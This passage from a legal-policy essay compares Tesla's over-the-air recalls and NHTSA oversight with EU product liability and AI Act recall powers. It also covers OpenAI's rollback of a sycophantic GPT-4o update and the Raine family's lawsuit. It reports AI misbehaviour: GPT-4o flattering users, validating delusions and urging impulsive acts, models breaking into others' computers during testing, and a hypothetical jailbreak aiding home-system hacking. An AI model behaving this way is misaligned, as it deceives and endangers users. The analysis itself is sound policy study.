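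Congress wrote these rules in the 1960s and 1970s, when a recall meant a trip to a workshop. Tesla can now update its cars' software over the internet, so it retains much of the control over them that the host of an AI model has over the model. Between 2021 and 2023, NHTSA and Tesla had to work out whether and how the old duties applied when the remedy was a download.

### A safety update without a recall

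Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. The driver has to watch the road throughout. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer switched on. In late September, without filing a recall, Tesla sent some of its cars an update that helped them detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, alert the driver and change speed.

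On October 12, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla about the omission. The agency said a company must file a recall notice whenever an over-the-air update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. It gave Tesla until November 1 to state whether it would file one and, if not, to explain its technical or legal reasons. Tesla could face penalties of up to $22,992 a day for each violation, up to a total of about $115 million, if it failed to answer.

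NHTSA also asked which incidents prompted the update, and whether it would have changed the outcome of each crash under investigation. Those questions matter because a company can call almost any safety patch an improvement. The judges in the machinery cases worried that recall duties would discourage makers from improving their products. NHTSA's rule partly avoids that problem, since Tesla can send ordinary upgrades without filing anything, but it gives the company a reason to describe a borderline fix as an upgrade.

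NHTSA sometimes accepts a safety update without a recall. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of a feature for moving a Tesla by remote control, after the company had sent out six updates, Electrek reported. None of the known incidents had involved a major crash, an airbag deployment or a tow, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), and NHTSA thought them too rare and minor to justify further action. The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

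### Reverting a version and removing a function

Late on October 23, 2021, eleven days after NHTSA's letter, Tesla released a new version of Full Self-Driving (Beta) to a limited group of early users. The system is more ambitious than Autopilot, but the driver still has to supervise it. The next morning, customers began to report false collision warnings and cars that braked for no reason. Two chips in the car could lose contact when one left a low-power mode, and the software then miscalculated the speed of nearby vehicles.

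Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) says the company responded within hours. It cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it restored an earlier version, switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, or did both. By that evening, its engineers had found the cause and written a fix, which they tested overnight and began sending out on Monday morning. On Tuesday, when the fix was already reaching cars, Tesla decided to conduct a recall. All 11,728 affected cars had the fix by November 12. Tesla had received 39 customer reports and knew of no crashes.

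A rollback can hardly go faster than this, yet it still left some users driving without emergency braking for a day or so. Tesla presumably thought that was safer than a car that might brake suddenly with another car close behind.

The next recall concerned an intentional feature, the "rolling stop" function that Full Self-Driving (Beta) had offered since October 2020. It let a car pass through an all-way-stop intersection at up to 5.6 miles per hour without first coming to a complete stop. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), it worked only if the driver had enabled it, the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla knew of no collisions. The company met with NHTSA twice in January 2022, decided the day after the second meeting to disable the function,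 and filed a recall covering 53,822 cars.

The cars stayed on the road and kept the rest of the system. So a recall can remove a single function while the product stays in use, which is roughly what people want when they ask an AI developer to roll back a dangerous capability. This recall also didn't require an injury first, although the function had been available for fifteen months when Tesla agreed to remove it.

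### The Autopilot recall

Meanwhile, the investigation that began with emergency vehicles had grown to cover Autopilot as a whole. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. In 145 of the remaining 467, the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111 the driver seemed to have switched off Autosteer by accident.

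In the other 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the 211, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). The investigators also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and found it an outlier because it did a lot of the driving but little to check that the driver was paying attention.

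Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis. But after seven weeks of meetings, it decided on December 5, 2023 to recall 2,031,220 cars "in the interest of resolving" the investigation, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). NHTSA had opened the case 28 months earlier. Tesla called the decision voluntary, as it had the other two, meaning that NHTSA had not ordered it. Because Tesla agreed to the recall, no court had to decide whether the law required it to act.

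Tesla reported as a defect that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. AI developers would call this a weak safeguard. Autosteer worked as designed, and the danger came from how people used it, but vehicle law could still treat the failure to prevent foreseeable misuse as a defect. The remedy left Autosteer in place and added larger alerts, stricter attention checks and a one-week suspension for drivers who kept ignoring the warnings. An AI developer that responds to a dangerous capability with a better classifier and account bans does much the same, though its job is harder because attackers, unlike most inattentive drivers, are trying to defeat the safeguard.

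The investigation also gives some reason to doubt that a company connected to its products knows what they are doing. Tesla's cars mostly sent it crash data only when an airbag or a similar device had deployed, and NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record. The agency found crashes with Autopilot engaged that the cars had never reported to Tesla. Similarly, the host of an AI model can see every request but not what a user does with the answer.

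### Did the update work?

NHTSA closed the investigation on April 25, 2024, and on the same day opened another, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), to find out whether Tesla's remedy had fixed the problem. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software, including crashes of all three types it had identified before.

In May, NHTSA set out its doubts in a letter, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Engineers at its test center had covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings started. One part of the remedy let drivers turn on Autopilot with a single pull of the control, so that an accidental steering movement would switch off the whole system and slow the car noticeably. In cars already on the road, this setting was off unless the owner turned it on in a menu, and the driver could reverse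 it even while driving. Tesla had also adjusted the sensitivity of the new attention checks since introducing them. It had sent out separate updates to reduce skidding and turn-lane collisions. These looked related to the original investigation, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had tried to get away with "the least possible remedy". The opt-in setting and the camera test support that view. The 20 crashes are weaker evidence, because a system in about two million cars could have 20 crashes in a few months and still be safer than before. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly figures on how far people drove with Autopilot on, with and without the remedy, which are needed to tell whether the remedy made the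 system safer.

The public hasn't seen Tesla's answers. Tesla requested confidential treatment for its entire first response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), and in August 2024 the agency gave it more time for some of its remaining responses. As of late 2026, three years after the recall, NHTSA does not appear to have published any conclusion about whether the remedy worked, and it is unclear whether the inquiry is still active.

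NHTSA does publish how many cars have the update. Its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492, or almost 99%. But a newer case involving Waymo's driverless cars suggests that a car can have the update and still have the problem. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because the cars could drive past stopped school buses. It had already finished updating every affected vehicle on November 17. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into that remedy too, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the updates were finished.

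Someone outside the company could ask these questions because the recall had put the defect and the promised remedy on record. NHTSA could also demand internal documents and run its own tests. (The test of Anthropic's new classifier, in the section on Claude Fable 5, is an AI counterpart.) The Autopilot inquiry suggests that such a check also needs a deadline and some published results.

### Reporting a fix that costs almost nothing

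Sending the download was easier for Tesla than the rest of the recall process. For each recall, it still had to file a report and plan to mail every owner a letter, often long after the cars had received the update.

| Recall | Tesla's decision | Start of download | Planned date for letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| False braking | October 26, 2021 | October 25, 2021 | December 28, 2021 |
| Rolling stop | January 20, 2022 | Early February 2022 | March 28, 2022 |
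| Autopilot | December 5, 2023 | About December 12, 2023 | February 10, 2024 |

Recall letters can still be useful after every car has been fixed, as in the false-braking case, where every car had the correction six weeks before the letters were due. An owner who learns of a past defect may understand a crash or a near miss differently, and a company that must report its fixes will find it harder to change a product silently. In one of the defect petitions before NHTSA in late 2026, the petitioner alleges that Ford knew why some of its engines were failing and released a software patch that raised their idling speed, without starting a recall or telling owners. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

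An AI developer could carry out the same duties at little cost. The duty to report to a regulator transfers more easily than the duty to notify the public, though, because a public notice could advertise a dangerous capability.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Tesla had a duty to report and remedy defects because a statute imposed one. Without the statute, the common-law rule against recall duties would have applied in most states, no matter how easily Tesla could update its cars. The Tesla cases are good evidence that a duty to report and remedy is workable for products that makers can patch remotely, but they don't show that AI developers already have such a duty.

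The statute also requires that a defect create an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in them. That standard leaves much open to dispute, as the Autopilot case shows, but NHTSA could count crashes and compare Tesla with its rivals. Defining a defect in a general-purpose AI model would be much harder. The ability to find security flaws in software also helps people fix them, and a regulator might have to act before anyone had used it to cause harm.

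A hosted model is easier to fix than a car in one respect, because its host has to change only the servers that run it. Tesla has to wait for each vehicle to install an update, and about 90% of the recalled cars had the Autopilot remedy by the company's first quarterly report on the recall. Some fixes may also not work on older hardware. When NHTSA (2026) stepped up a separate investigation of how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, it set out to learn which cars could take Tesla's latest update.

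Deciding what to remove is the harder problem. Tesla could list the exact conditions under which a car would roll through a stop sign, disable that function, and test the result at a stop sign. A language model usually has no separate component for planning cyberattacks, and testers can try only a tiny share of the prompts that might elicit that ability. Some driving behavior is just as hard to isolate. NHTSA is still trying to find out why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the update, even though the rule against it is as simple to state as the one about stop signs.

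## European rules that tie liability and recall to control

American vehicle law would have required Tesla to remedy defects in its cars even if it could not update them remotely. In the European Union, a manufacturer's ability to update its product now helps determine whether it must pay for injuries, under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. The directive helps injured people claim compensation, but it gives nobody the power to intervene before an injury occurs. A separate law, the AI Act, provides that power by letting the European Commission (the EU's executive) request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

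A directive requires the EU's member countries to change their own laws, in this case by December 9, 2026. Injured people then sue in national courts, where they must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market on or after December 9, 2026. The original wording started a day later, leaving products launched on December 9 under neither the old law nor the new one, until a correction in May 2026 fixed it. A 1985 directive still governs older products, including every AI model already on sale, though it was never clear whether that directive covered software. An older model could come under the new rules if its developer modified it substantially, because those rules treat a substantially modified product as a new one.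 Retraining that adds unforeseen abilities and new risks might qualify, but a better classifier presumably wouldn't.

### Software, control and the timing of a defect

Article 4 includes software in its definition of a product. Under the recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, this covers software supplied through the cloud or as a service, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A hosted chatbot is therefore a product in the European Union, while American courts have not settled whether it is one. The recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, so as in *Garcia*, a claimant would do better to blame the system's design than the text of an answer.

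Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control over a product if it supplies or approves components, updates or modifications. It also has control if it has "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", itself or through somebody else, even if it never uses that ability. The developer of a hosted model therefore keeps control for as long as it serves the model, even through a partner's cloud.

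This control affects which date a court uses when it judges the product's safety. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have traditionally asked what people could expect when the product went on sale. If the manufacturer retains control, the court must also consider the moment when that control ended. For a hosted model still in service, control hasn't ended, so the court would presumably judge the model as it was on the day of the injury.

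Control also removes a defense. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defense if the defect lies in software, an update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, or if it results from "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety". The developer of a hosted model controls all of its software, so this defense is almost entirely unavailable.

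The new approach matters most when a danger develops after release. If the model could already plan a cyberattack at launch, the developer would struggle to prove that the defect came later. But if the model was harmless until outsiders built agent software around it, the developer may now be liable for leaving it unchanged, whereas under the old approach it could have argued that the model was harmless at launch.

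### Liability for not patching

None of this requires a developer to patch anything. Under Recital 51, the directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates or upgrades". This is consistent with liability for not patching, which works differently from a duty to patch.

A developer breaches a duty to patch as soon as it fails to act, and a regulator could step in before anyone is hurt. The directive has no effect until someone suffers damage, so no one can use it to stop a developer from deciding that a patch costs more than the claims it expects and leaving the danger in place.

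In another way, liability is stricter than a duty. A developer can meet a duty of reasonable care by making a reasonable attempt to patch a product, but under the directive it must still pay if the product remained defective, however hard it tried. The directive has no equivalent of the American comparison between burden and harm, although the cost of safety might influence what a court thinks the public is entitled to expect.

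The developer has one defense based on knowledge. It can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so avoiding tests doesn't help it, although it might under the American rules. Some countries may abolish the defense, at least for certain products.

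Legislators also tried not to discourage improvements, a concern shared by the American judges who rejected recall duties. Under Article 7(3), a court can't find a product defective merely because a better version or an update came out later. A court may consider a recall, but the recall doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective.

Recital 51 leaves some doubt about which missing updates Article 11 covers. The recital discusses security updates that repair a product's own vulnerabilities, while the article refers more broadly to safety. A developer might use the recital to argue for a narrow reading of the article, because a model's skill at attacking other people's computers, unlike a jailbreak, does not look like a vulnerability in the model itself.

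### Which damage and which products count

Only individuals can claim. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers property damage, unless the owner used the property only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work.

The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or leaked data, which leaves a large gap for dangerous AI capabilities. If criminals use a model to shut down a factory, the factory's owner has no claim under the directive for the money it loses. If they shut down a hospital, an injured patient may have a claim but the hospital does not. Victims of an engineered disease would fit the rules much better.

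People whose losses are excluded have to rely on other national law, which usually requires them to prove fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back.

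The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model's weights would usually qualify. A company that charges for the software does not qualify. Neither does one that takes users' personal data in exchange, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. A company that builds another developer's exempt model into a commercial product can be liable for the model's defects.

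### A model released in January and an injury in June

Suppose a developer releases a hosted model in January 2027. In March, a researcher tells the developer that a simple jailbreak gets the model to help people hack home heating systems. The developer does nothing. In June, a stranger uses the jailbreak to hack a home's heating system, and the boiler injures a woman who lives there and has never used the model.

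She spends €40,000 on medical treatment and loses €20,000 in income. Repairs to her home cost €15,000, and recovering her family photographs costs €2,000. Her employer loses €300,000 because she was working on an important contract. Under the directive, she can claim all €77,000 of her losses, but her employer cannot claim any of its own.

The new rules cover the model because it was released in January, and the woman can claim under them even though she was not a customer. Her first difficulty is proving that the attacker used this model. The developer may have the records, and Article 9 lets a court order their disclosure once she shows that her claim is plausible. If the developer refuses, the court will presume that the model was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but too difficult to prove for technical reasons. The developer can try to rebut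 any of these presumptions.

The developer can't defend itself by arguing that the jailbreak was unknown in January, because it still controlled the model when the researcher reported the jailbreak in March. It also can't reduce its liability to the victim by blaming the attacker. Under Article 13, a third party's actions do not reduce that liability if a defect also caused the damage. The developer might also argue that a rival's model would have given the attacker the same help. The directive has no specific rule about that argument, and a national court would probably treat it as a question of causation.

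Small changes to the facts would alter the claim:

| Change to the example | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The developer adds a classifier in April, but the attacker gets past it | The claim survives if the model with the classifier is still defective |
| The attack happens in February, before the report | The developer can argue that nobody could have discovered the problem, but the researcher's success a month later weakens the argument |
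| The developer released the model in November 2026 and never substantially modified it | The 1985 directive applies |
| The developer withdraws the model in April | The attacker can't use it in June |

Between March and June, neither the researcher nor the woman can use the directive to make the developer act. The woman's claim still depends on whether the model was defective.

### Is a capability that criminals misuse a defect?

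A kitchen knife isn't defective just because someone can stab a person with it. A developer could similarly argue that a model that is good at computer security works as designed, and that a criminal who misuses it is responsible for the results.

The recitals give this argument some support. Under them, misuse is foreseeable if it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and their examples, a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behavior of children, are very different from a deliberate attack. Recital 46 describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which seems to exclude crime. However, that recital explains a rule about obvious malfunctions and may not limit the general definition of a defect.

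Recital 55 keeps a manufacturer liable when a third party exploits a security vulnerability, but it assumes that the product was already defective. It therefore may not help victims of a cyberattack carried out with a model's help. The attacker is more like a burglar using a good crowbar than one opening a faulty lock, because the attack does not exploit a defect in the model.

A claimant has a better case if she focuses on the safeguards. A court must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, and a developer that advertises protection against cyberattacks leads the public to expect some protection. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, the court must also consider any failure to prevent it. A classifier has that purpose, though it is only one component of the product the developer supplies. A ban on hacking in the terms of use wouldn't protect the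 developer, because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

She could also argue that the model lacked the safety that the law requires. Under Article 10, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage she suffered. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce certain very large-scale risks, but legislators may not have meant that requirement to protect a single burned resident.

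The directive probably puts more pressure on developers to repair weak safeguards than to remove dangerous capabilities. No court has ruled on this yet, and judges may decide that the public is entitled to expect very powerful models not to help strangers commit serious crimes.

### What the Commission can request under the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, from the AI systems that companies build with them. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT model behind it is a general-purpose model. The most capable models are classed as having "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the EU. Under Article 55, their developers must assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. These regulatory duties continue after release, but developers can usually choose how to fulfil them.

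The Commission can make more specific demands under Article 93. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission's consolidated text as of July 27, 2026, marks no changes from that year's amendments. The Commission may request three kinds of measures where "necessary and appropriate":

- Steps to comply with the Act's basic obligations for general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation.
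- Measures to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level.
- Restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Under a separate power, described in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and can request access to it, including its source code. Oddly, Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission requests mitigation but does not expressly require one before it requests a recall. The Commission would still have to show that a recall was necessary, and EU law's general principle of proportionality would make a recall hard to justify if a classifier would be enough.

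Before requesting any of these measures, the Commission's AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If, during these talks, the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. Tesla's Autopilot recall came out of a similar negotiation. Article 93 sets no deadline for the talks and has no equivalent of NHTSA's follow-up inquiry, although the Commission could use its other powers to check whether the developer keeps its promise.

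The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and the 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from the organizations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. Article 93 uses the same words for models without defining them again. The developer of a hosted model could comply with a request for either by switching the model off only in the EU, but an attacker elsewhere could still use it against European targets.

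A "request" under Article 93 is close to an order, because a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The obligations on general-purpose models had already applied for a year, but until then the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them.

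### Duties to correct AI systems

Article 20 of the Act sets out a more explicit duty to act. A provider that has reason to think its "high-risk" AI system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, even if no authority has asked it to. High-risk systems include those used in areas such as recruitment and medical devices, but a general chatbot does not fall into the category just because it has a dangerous capability. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed these rules until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for the rest.

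The same law created a narrower duty. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), two new prohibitions have applied since December 2, 2026 to AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. This kind of misuse led to the restrictions on Grok's image editing. Companies may not supply a system designed to produce such material. They also may not supply an ordinary system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it, unless the system has reasonable safeguards to prevent this and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

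This comes very close to a duty to patch. A company that had good safeguards at launch must still respond when users find a way around them. What it must do depends partly on how much control it has over the system. Recital 12 suggests that a provider with effective control, for example through a website, may have to track misuse and let people report it. Any corrections must be reasonable given how the company released the system, including whether it was open source.

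Even here, the law does not require the company to remove the capability. The recital states that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images, and most of the measures it suggests are safeguards, such as filters, trained refusals and limits on use. Legislators could write a similar rule for cyberattacks or biological weapons but have not done so far.

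The amendments also gave the AI Office responsibility for most systems that a company or group builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can withdraw or recall these systems after notifying the authorities in the countries affected. For example, if OpenAI broke the new rules on intimate images, the AI Office could act against ChatGPT without using Article 93 against the underlying model.

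### The Code of Practice after release

The Act leaves much open about what counts as mitigating a systemic risk. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a more detailed way to comply. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and several of the commitments in that chapter continue after release.

Signatories promise to monitor their models in use, for instance through user feedback, incident reports and rewards for people who find flaws. They must also give some independent evaluators free access. If they learn something that undermines their earlier case for the model's safety, they must reassess the risks and update the report they gave the AI Office. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days of learning of them, depending on the harm.

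The most important commitment here is to keep systemic risks at a level the developer has defined as acceptable. If a risk exceeds that level, or soon will, the developer must add mitigations, reassess the model and, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall it. Signatories have therefore agreed to consider the measures in Article 93 before the Commission requests them. But each developer sets its own threshold, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny, so a developer that tolerates more risk may never have to withdraw a model.

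Someone inside the company must also be responsible for noticing the problem and acting on it. O'Brien and colleagues left open who should have the authority to start a correction. The Code's eighth commitment offers a partial answer. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission, examines this commitment in detail. Developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the process works. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. That should make it harder for a warning to get lost between departments. However, a company could meet this commitment without giving any of those people the power to switch off a model.

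The Code has limited legal force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only official harmonized standards create a presumption that a developer has complied with the Act. The Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to give the Code general validity throughout the EU, which could have extended it to companies that hadn't signed. Developers that haven't signed must still meet the Act's obligations but can propose other ways to do so.

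### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

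In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews report, links the requests to incidents that summer in which the two companies' models broke into other organizations' computers. The AI Office had found the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed insufficient.

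Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the incidents happened while the companies were testing their models, whereas Article 93 mainly helps control what a developer supplies to the market. A recall would not stop a company from running the same model in its own laboratory.

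The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 against any model by early December 2026. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission's response to the incidents as putting questions to the two companies. It is therefore unclear how much evidence the Commission would need before requesting a recall, and how quickly it could act if a model already in public use turned out to be dangerous.

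## How GPT-4o was rolled back and later retired

Developers already roll back and withdraw models without waiting for a regulator. OpenAI did both with GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024 and used as ChatGPT's default model. In April 2025, the company reversed an update that had made the model flatter its users, and in February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Between those dates, families began suing OpenAI over deaths they linked to the model.

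### The April 2025 update

A sycophantic model seeks the user's approval at the expense of honest or helpful answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that such a model may learn to exploit quirks in the people who rate its answers instead of improving them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

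OpenAI's updates involve further training. The model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each one affects how the model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

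OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the model's sycophancy. The offline tests, which use prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, and so did ratings and usage data from a trial with a small number of users. The trial result is not very reassuring in hindsight, because thumbs-up ratings, which were part of the evidence for releasing the model, had also helped make it sycophantic.

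Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It relied on the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
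| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday, April 27 | Recognized the problem and, late that night, edited the system prompt to reduce it |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Finished the rollback, after about 24 hours, and published a short explanation |
| Friday, May 2 | Published the longer account |

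By Sunday, users were widely complaining that ChatGPT supported "outright delusions and destructive ideas", in the words of VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI itself decided to roll back the update, and neither of its accounts mentions a legal duty or a request from a regulator. The rollback disrupted users little, since they had had the new version for less than a week. The episode harmed those who had taken the model's bad advice in the meantime. Nobody knows how many there were, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

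OpenAI then changed its release process. The safety tests that could block a launch had mostly dealt with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. OpenAI said it would also treat problems with personality, reliability and similar traits as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It also said it would announce even subtle updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the effect to be small.

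Outsiders know about the testers' doubts only because OpenAI chose to reveal them. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight and did not mention the testers. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary, called the company's initial explanation "paper thin". When Tesla rolled back its false-braking update in 2021, federal law required it to report the cause, the dates and the number of complaints, but OpenAI had no comparable duty.

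### An earlier version to return to

This rollback was about as easy as a rollback can be, because the problem behavior came from a single update and OpenAI had a saved version from a few days earlier that was nearly as useful. Developers who discover a dangerous capability may not have such a version. If a model can plan cyberattacks because it has become better at reasoning and programming generally, the versions from the past year may all share that ability, and the last one without it may be much worse at everything else.

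The version OpenAI restored was also safe only compared with the update it replaced. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while before the update made this much worse. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had been confiding in GPT-4o for months, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update. He had presumably been using the version OpenAI later restored, or a very similar one. Restoring an older model removes whatever the latest update added, but it leaves problems in the older model that nobody has yet recognized.

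### What the Raine family says OpenAI could have changed

Adam's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Their lawyers at Edelson PC filed the *First Amended Complaint* that October, detailing what they think the company knew and could have done. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image for signs of danger. It flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded his age. The system never ended a conversation, though the complaint says OpenAI already had the means to do so, because ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted books and song lyrics.

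The complaint also describes two changes that the family says weakened the safeguards. Five days before GPT-4o launched, OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss suicide with an instruction to let users feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, nine months after the launch, the company took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care" instead. On this account, OpenAI needed only to restore a safeguard it had removed. Ostrovsky (2025) reported that the family's lawyers believe these claims change the case from one of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

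The numbers do not show whether the old rule would have saved Adam. His use of ChatGPT rose steeply after the February change, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, but that doesn't show that the change caused the rise. The moderation system also gave the last image he sent a score of 0% for self-harm risk. A system that scored each message separately would have missed that warning, while one that analyzed the whole history might have caught it. Ending a conversation with someone in distress is also risky, particularly if the person has nobody else to turn to.

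The family has stronger evidence that OpenAI's tests did not resemble normal use. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions in tests that asked a single question. When OpenAI later tested it over several turns of conversation, it scored 73.5%. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and that it had learned this "over time". The family infers in its complaint that OpenAI knew about the weakness and deliberately kept the product on the market. OpenAI did not say in the post when it found out, and the timing is likely to matter a great deal at trial.

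The family wants damages, including punitive damages, and a refund of Adam's subscription. It also asks the court to order changes to ChatGPT, including:

- age verification and parental controls;
- an automatic end to conversations about self-harm or methods of suicide, and refusals that users cannot get around;
- reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts;
- clear warnings about psychological dependence;
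- quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

The family did not directly ask the court to make OpenAI withdraw GPT-4o, but one request in the body of the complaint might have had a similar effect. It would have required OpenAI to delete models built from conversations with Adam and other minors.

The complaint also makes no claim for failure to recall or retrofit, although California is one of the few states that allow one. It relies on defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, along with consumer law and the usual claims after a death. Adam's parents may have left out a recall claim because they don't need a duty that begins after a sale. OpenAI was still supplying the model on the night he died, so they can argue that the product was defective then. The case fits Smith's suggestion that courts should look at what a company knew at its latest transaction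 with the user.

### OpenAI's defense

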